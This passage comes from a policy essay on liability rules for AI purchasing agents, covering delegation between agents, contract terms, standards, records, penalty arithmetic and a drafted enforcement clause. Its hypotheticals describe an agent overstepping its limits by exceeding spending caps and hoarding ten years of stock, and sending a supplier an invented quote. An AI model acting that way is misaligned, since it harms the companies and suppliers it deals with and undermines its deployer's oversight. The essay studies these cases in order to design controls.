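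The manufacturer's scope forbids its agent to hire other agents, but another company might allow it. If that company's purchasing agent asks a freight firm's agent to arrange a delivery, two deployers, two models and possibly two platforms are involved. Srinivasan argues that laws like AB 316 assume a simple chain of developer, deployer and user, and that policymakers should require systems for tracing actions before harm occurs.

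The draft AI AGENT Act would let an agent pass on its authority only with the user's "express, specific, and revocable authorization", and would put the second agent under the same duties. The rule is sound for delegated authority, but an agent that buys a service from another company's agent isn't always delegating authority.

A better test is whose money and permissions the second agent uses. If the freight firm's agent offers a delivery for $600 and hires its own lorry, the purchasing company has bought a service. The $600 counts towards the purchasing company's caps, and the freight firm is responsible for its own agent. If the second agent may spend up to $3,000 from the purchasing company's account, it is acting as that company's helper. The full $3,000 should then count towards the caps immediately, and the purchasing company should remain responsible for how it is spent. Both agents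 should record the same task number so that an investigator can follow the job across the two companies.

The freight firm's agent might hire a third agent, and so on. A rule could require the original deployer's approval each time someone passes on access to its money. This would slow down long chains, but a company can't rely on its spending cap unless it knows everyone who can spend its money.

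### When contracts push the loss onto the smallest party

If companies could bargain freely, they might assign each duty to whoever could perform it at the lowest cost, whatever the law said. But a small manufacturer that clicks "accept" on a platform's standard terms hasn't negotiated them. If those terms limit the platform's liability to a year's fees, $2,400, and the platform fails to stop an agent that causes a $60,000 loss, the manufacturer bears $57,600 of it. The platform therefore has little financial reason to improve its stop function.

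The problem is worse if the terms also require the manufacturer to cover third-party claims. A small manufacturer may go bankrupt, leaving a supplier unpaid even though a much larger company caused the harm.

The rules differ on how much a contract can change. According to ActuIA, no contract clause can defeat an injured person's claim under the EU directive. Under the draft AI AGENT Act, neither contracts nor user consent can waive an agent's duties. The EU AI Act is more permissive in one situation. Under *Article 25*, a company that puts its own name on an existing high-risk system becomes its provider, but a contract can allocate the obligations differently.

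A complete ban on moving losses by contract would go too far. A platform may reasonably charge less if a large, well-insured deployer agrees to bear more risk. The law could leave such bargains alone while protecting outsiders and small firms:

> 1. A party may pay someone else to perform its duty under this rule, but remains responsible to the regulator for that duty.
> 2. A contract between two parties does not limit what either owes to anyone outside the contract.
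> 3. A party may not use standard terms to make a smaller business bear a loss that the first party caused by breaching its own duty under this rule.

The first paragraph follows the market access rule, under which a broker stays responsible for checks it delegates to a customer. Under the third paragraph, the platform couldn't rely on its $2,400 limit if it failed to stop the agent as the law required. The manufacturer would still bear the losses from its own mistakes, such as authorising a five-year contract or leaving the stock limit at ten years' supply. Platforms would probably raise their prices to cover the extra risk, so careful deployers would pay somewhat more for a stop function that works.

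## Making the duties enforceable

An enforcer needs a binding instrument, evidence of what the agent did, and a penalty large enough to matter. Much of the technical detail, such as how a gateway checks an order, will probably be in a standard, which is voluntary until something else gives it legal force.

### Six routes from standard to law

| Route | How the standard gains force | Current example | Status in late 2026 |
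|---|---|---|---|
| Statute | A law tells companies to use or consider it | Montana's SB 212, on AI in critical infrastructure | Enacted |
| Presumption of conformity | Authorities treat a company that follows it as compliant | EN 18286, an EU standard on quality management | In effect since 14 October |
| Safe harbour | Following it helps a company defeat a claim | Texas's HB 149, which refers to a NIST framework | In force since January |
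| Reasonable care | A court compares the company's conduct with it | NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, as evidence in negligence cases | Available under existing case law |
| Contract | A customer or bank insists on it | PCI DSS, the card industry's security standard | In force, but NIST's agent standards are still in development |
| Insurance | An insurer makes it a condition of cover | AI liability policies from HSB, Armilla and Munich Re | On sale |

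Statutes can be a weak way to make duties enforceable. Fryc reports in *Incentives or Obligations?* that Montana requires deployers to have a risk management framework that considers external standards. A company could consider a standard's advice on spending caps, reject it and still comply. Colorado's 2024 AI Act would have required deployers' programmes to align with NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent, but the legislature replaced the Act before it took effect.

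A drafter also has to decide which version of the standard the law refers to. Texas refers to the "most recent version" of NIST's document, so NIST, a federal agency, can change a defence under Texas law without a vote in the state legislature. Naming a fixed version avoids that, but the version becomes outdated. The regulator could instead adopt each new version after a consultation.

### Europe's late standards

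A harmonised standard is one that the European Commission has asked a European standards body to write. The presumption of conformity begins only when the Commission has reviewed the standard and published its reference in the EU's Official Journal, according to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions.

The Commission asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards on high-risk AI in May 2023. The two bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). To save time, they decided to skip the final vote on standards that passed a public enquiry. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that comments from the enquiry would be left for the next version of each standard.

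CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced the first of these standards in July. Its reference in the Official Journal took effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. A company that adopted the standard in August therefore had no presumption of conformity for about two months.

The other standards were still in development in late October. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1*, a draft on logging, is planned for publication on 30 May 2027. That is six months before the duties for the high-risk uses listed in the AI Act apply, so another long delay would mean companies had to comply before the standard was published.

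Private bodies write these standards, so it is important to know who influenced them. If platform vendors wrote most of a purchasing standard, for example, they might place the costly checks on deployers. On 27 November the European Ombudsman asked for more openness about how these standards are developed (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

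EN 18286 wouldn't help the manufacturer much in any case. It covers companies that provide AI systems, and even an excellent quality management system might not limit an order to $5,000.

### What the American safe harbours protect

Under the Texas Legislature's *H.B. No. 149*, a defendant isn't liable if it discovers its own violation through an internal review while substantially complying with NIST's profile for generative AI or another recognised framework. Complying with a framework isn't enough by itself. A defendant that discovers its violation through testing or outside feedback also has a defence, even if it follows no framework.

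This encourages companies to look for problems, but the defence doesn't require them to report a violation or return what they earned from it. The Act mainly prohibits conduct such as intentional discrimination and doesn't regulate purchasing, so a drafter could copy only its structure.

Colorado has moved away from this approach. According to Rice's *SB 189* (2026), the state's replacement law drops both the defence based on NIST's framework and a presumption that compliant companies used reasonable care. It instead gives companies 60 days to correct a violation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) reports that the governor signed the replacement on 14 May. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, though a lawsuit by xAI could delay it.

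A safe harbour protects the public only as well as the standard behind it, and NIST's frameworks don't contain a maximum order value.

### Courts, customers and insurers

Even if no statute mentions an industry standard, American courts often accept it in negligence cases as evidence of what care was reasonable. The two decisions Fryc quotes on this point involved a school district and a cruise line, so we can only guess how much weight a court would give NIST's framework in a case about an AI agent. Following a standard isn't a complete defence. In one case Fryc cites, a court allowed punitive damages against a manufacturer that had met industry standards but resisted safer designs to save money.

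Contracts can enforce duties faster than courts can. Shops follow PCI DSS, the security standard for card payments, because their agreements with banks require it. A large customer could likewise refuse to trade with agents that have no gateway. NIST's work on agents isn't binding, but Pillsbury (2026) expects it to influence procurement requirements and supervisors' expectations.

Insurers could charge less for an agent with a tested stop function. Agent Liability's *United States AI Regulation Operators Guide 2026* lists the three insurers in the table and advises companies to check existing policies for AI exclusions, but it doesn't show that any insurer requires spending caps. Insurers may also have little reason to stop an agent from hoarding cardboard, because the harm falls mainly on the company that bought it and may not lead to a claim they have to pay.

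### What an enforcer has to prove

Suppose the purchasing agent places a $7,000 order on 12 March. The bank statement proves the payment but not the breach, because the manufacturer could reply that the cap was $8,000 that day, or that a designated employee released the order as an emergency. To answer either claim, the regulator has to reconstruct the rules that applied when the agent acted.

| Fact to prove | Record that proves it | Outside evidence to compare |
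|---|---|---|
| What the agent was allowed to do | Each version of the task scope, with dates | A copy lodged with an outsider |
| What it was able to do | Permissions and working logins | The agent platform's settings |
| Which limit applied, and how much the agent had used | Budgets, caps and running totals | The payment provider's caps |
| Whether a person approved | Name, time and the information on the reviewer's screen | Staff rosters |
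| What the agent did | Requests, the gateway's responses and messages sent | Suppliers' emails and invoices |
| Whether someone moved the limit | Old figure, new figure, person and reason | A copy lodged with an outsider |

The last record is easy to forget but may matter most. If someone raises the $5,000 cap to $8,000 at 2 p.m. and restores it an hour later, a regulator who sees only the current settings will not know the cap was changed.

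Texas's investigative powers wouldn't easily produce this evidence. After a complaint, the attorney general can demand a "high-level description" of a system's purpose, outputs and safeguards, as well as other documents reasonably necessary to the investigation, but a company can't provide a log it never kept. The complaint mechanism is also limited to consumers, defined in the Act as individuals acting for themselves or their households, so a supplier that received an invented quote couldn't use it.

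### Who keeps the records, and for how long

The deployer should hold the full set of records, because only it has the stock records and the reasons for each limit. The agent platform should separately keep its log of tool calls, and the payment provider should keep its log of payments and refusals. An investigator can then compare records from companies with different interests.

To make later edits detectable, the deployer can give an outside body a digital fingerprint of each day's records, which is a short code that software calculates from the file. If anyone changes a line, the file no longer matches the code. The outside body never has to read the company's data. The separate logs are still necessary because a fingerprint can't reveal an action that nobody recorded.

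The EU AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs is too short for these clauses. The aggregation rule covers parts of one project ordered within 12 months, so the first order could be deleted from the log before the agent placed the last. Colorado's new law requires companies to keep compliance records for at least three years. The same period would suit the purchasing agent's logs, counted from when the agent stops or its last contract ends, whichever is later.

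Keeping everything that long reduces privacy, because emails and prompts contain people's names. The deployer could delete the model's full prompts and outputs after a year, unless an investigation is under way, but keep the orders, approvals, limit changes and messages to suppliers.

If records are missing, a civil court should presume that they would have shown a breach unless the deployer proves otherwise. Without this presumption, a deployer whose logs showed a breach would do better to lose them than to keep them. Criminal cases shouldn't use the presumption, since a lost file doesn't prove that anyone acted knowingly.

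### Strict liability, negligence and failure to prevent

Now suppose the records prove that the agent exceeded its limit, but nobody can discover why the gateway let the order through.

| Basis of liability | What the regulator must prove | What the company can answer | Who loses if the cause stays unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability | The agent exceeded the limit | Only that it didn't | The company |
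| Negligence | The agent exceeded the limit because the company took too little care | That it took reasonable care | Usually the regulator |
| Failure to prevent | The agent exceeded the limit | That it had adequate procedures | The company, unless it can prove its procedures |

The best-known failure-to-prevent offence is in the UK Bribery Act 2010. A company is guilty if someone performing services for it pays a bribe to win business for it, even if its directors didn't know about the bribe. The company has a defence if it proves that it had adequate procedures to prevent bribery.

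Firms can find it hard to predict which procedures a jury will consider "adequate". Skansen Interiors, a small London refurbishment firm, reported bribes by its own former managing director and argued that a business of its size didn't need elaborate procedures, but a jury convicted it in 2018. The firm had stopped trading and had no assets, so the judge gave it an absolute discharge, meaning no punishment.

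A 2023 UK law created a similar offence for fraud, which came into force in September 2025 and applies only to large organisations. Neither offence fits an AI agent well, because each depends on a crime by an associated person, and software can't commit a crime. An offence for agents should therefore apply when an agent exceeds its limit.

Strict liability suits the basic breach because it is easy to establish whether an order exceeded $5,000. It also gives the company a reason to take precautions the regulator hasn't thought of. But a heavy penalty for an undetectable software fault would be unfair, and might lead small firms to avoid agents entirely. A drafter can make the company return its gain after any breach but allow an adequate-procedures defence against the rest of the penalty.

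### Why a $200,000 breach needs a $4 million penalty

The economist Gary Becker set out the basic calculation in 1968. A company that cares only about money will comply if the expected penalty is at least as large as the gain. Let *G* be the gain, *p* the chance of detection and *F* the penalty:

$$pF \ge G \quad\text{so}\quad F \ge \frac{G}{p} = \frac{\$200{,}000}{0.05} = \$4{,}000{,}000$$

If a group of companies saves $200,000 by letting its agents ignore their limits, and regulators detect 5% of such breaches, a $1 million fine costs it only $50,000 on average. The required penalty depends heavily on the detection rate:

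| Chance of detection | Minimum penalty |
|---|---|
| 1% | $20 million |
| 5% | $4 million |
| 20% | $1 million |
| 50% | $400,000 |

Current state penalties for a single violation are far below $4 million. Texas sets $80,000 to $200,000 for each violation that a company can't cure, so reaching $4 million would take at least 20 violations. ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* gives Colorado's maximum as $20,000, so reaching $4 million there would take 200. A purchasing rule has to specify whether 200 excessive orders count as 200 violations or one.

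A right to cure can reduce the expected penalty to zero. In Texas, the attorney general can't sue a company that corrects a violation within 60 days of receiving notice, documents the correction and changes its policies as needed. A company could break a rule that has a cure period until someone noticed, then stop without penalty. Colorado's design is better because the attorney general can refuse a cure period for knowing or repeated violations.

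Limited assets weaken deterrence further. If the company owns only $1 million, a $4 million fine is effectively a $1 million fine, and the detection rate would have to rise to 20% to deter the breach. Good records, which make breaches easier to detect, can therefore deter more than a larger statutory fine. A fine based on a 5% chance of detection also won't deter managers who think the chance is 1%, and the regulator can't measure the rate accurately because it doesn't know how many breaches it missed. Very large fines also give companies more reason to hide evidence.

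Other sanctions cover some of these gaps:

- Disgorgement, which makes the company give up its gain, prevents it from profiting after it is caught. By itself, it is a weak deterrent. At a 5% detection rate, the company expects to repay $10,000 and keep $190,000.
- Suspension still hurts a company that can't pay a fine. It must follow the people who control the deployment, or they can restart the agent through a new company.
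- Personal certification gives an officer something to lose even if the company is insolvent. The certificate has to describe what the controls do, as the broker Knight Capital's did not.

When a company reports its own breach, detection is certain, so the calculation supports a much lower penalty. Returning the gain and paying for the investigation may be enough.

### Is existing law enough?

Supporters of existing law can point out that companies already answer for what their software does. Agent Liability cites the Air Canada chatbot decision and *Mata v. Avianca*, in which a New York court penalised lawyers for submitting cases that ChatGPT had invented. The UK's regulators described how existing law applies to personal agents in their October joint statement.

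New rules can become obsolete or prove unworkable. Colorado's first AI law required risk management programmes and annual impact assessments, and critics called it too complex. Its replacement leaves algorithmic discrimination to existing anti-discrimination law, as Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* explains.

The argument for specific rules is that existing law usually depends on a victim who knows about the harm and can prove it. The Air Canada customer had the chatbot's written promise as evidence. But a supplier that lowers its price because of an invented quote may never find out, and nobody has an obvious claim when an agent accumulates ten years' supply of cardboard. The two cases are also weak evidence that courts can handle agents, because both concerned text that software wrote, not a long series of purchases and contracts.

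Connecticut has taken a middle course by amending its existing discrimination law. According to Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026), employers there can't use an automated tool as a defence to a discrimination claim, and courts may consider anti-bias testing as mitigation.

Existing law is probably enough to deal with lies, discrimination and broken contracts if someone keeps the evidence. Among specific rules, a duty to keep records has the strongest case because it helps courts apply the laws they already have. Limits on stock, spending and duration need their own legislation because no general law requires a company to set them in advance.

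### A record and penalty clause for the purchasing agent

> 1. The deployer must record every version of the task scope, permissions and limits; every action by the agent and response by the gateway; all budget use; every approval or refusal; and every change to a limit, with the time, the person and the reason.
> 2. The agent platform and the payment provider must keep their own records. The deployer must lodge a digital fingerprint of its records with an independent body each day.
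> 3. Each party must keep its records for three years after the agent stops or its last contract ends, whichever is later. The deployer may delete full prompts and outputs after one year, except messages sent to outsiders and anything an investigation needs.
> 4. If a required record is missing or altered, a civil court must presume that it would have shown a breach by the party responsible for keeping it, unless that party proves otherwise.
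> 5. A party responsible for making a limit work is in breach if the limit fails, and must give up any gain. The regulator may also impose a penalty, unless that party proves it had adequate procedures to prevent the breach.
> 6. The gain returned and the penalty together may not exceed 20 times the gain or 20 times the amount by which the agent exceeded the limit, whichever is larger. If the party promptly reports its own breach, it need only return the gain and pay the regulator's costs.
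> 7. The regulator may suspend a deployment, and any other deployment under common control that does the same task, until the deployer has corrected the fault.
> 8. Before deployment and at each renewal, a named officer must certify that the gateway rejects every order above the limits and that the records are complete. Knowingly giving a false certificate is an offence.
> 9. No party may insure itself against a penalty under this rule or have someone else pay it.

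Suppose a buyer raised the cap on 12 March so that the agent could place the $7,000 order, which saved the manufacturer $900. The agent exceeded its proper limit by $2,000, so the manufacturer would owe up to $40,000, including the $900. If the manufacturer noticed the change in its own log and reported it that week, it would owe $900 and the regulator's costs. If it deleted the entry instead, the day's fingerprint would no longer match, and the manufacturer would have to prove under the fourth paragraph that the missing entry was harmless.
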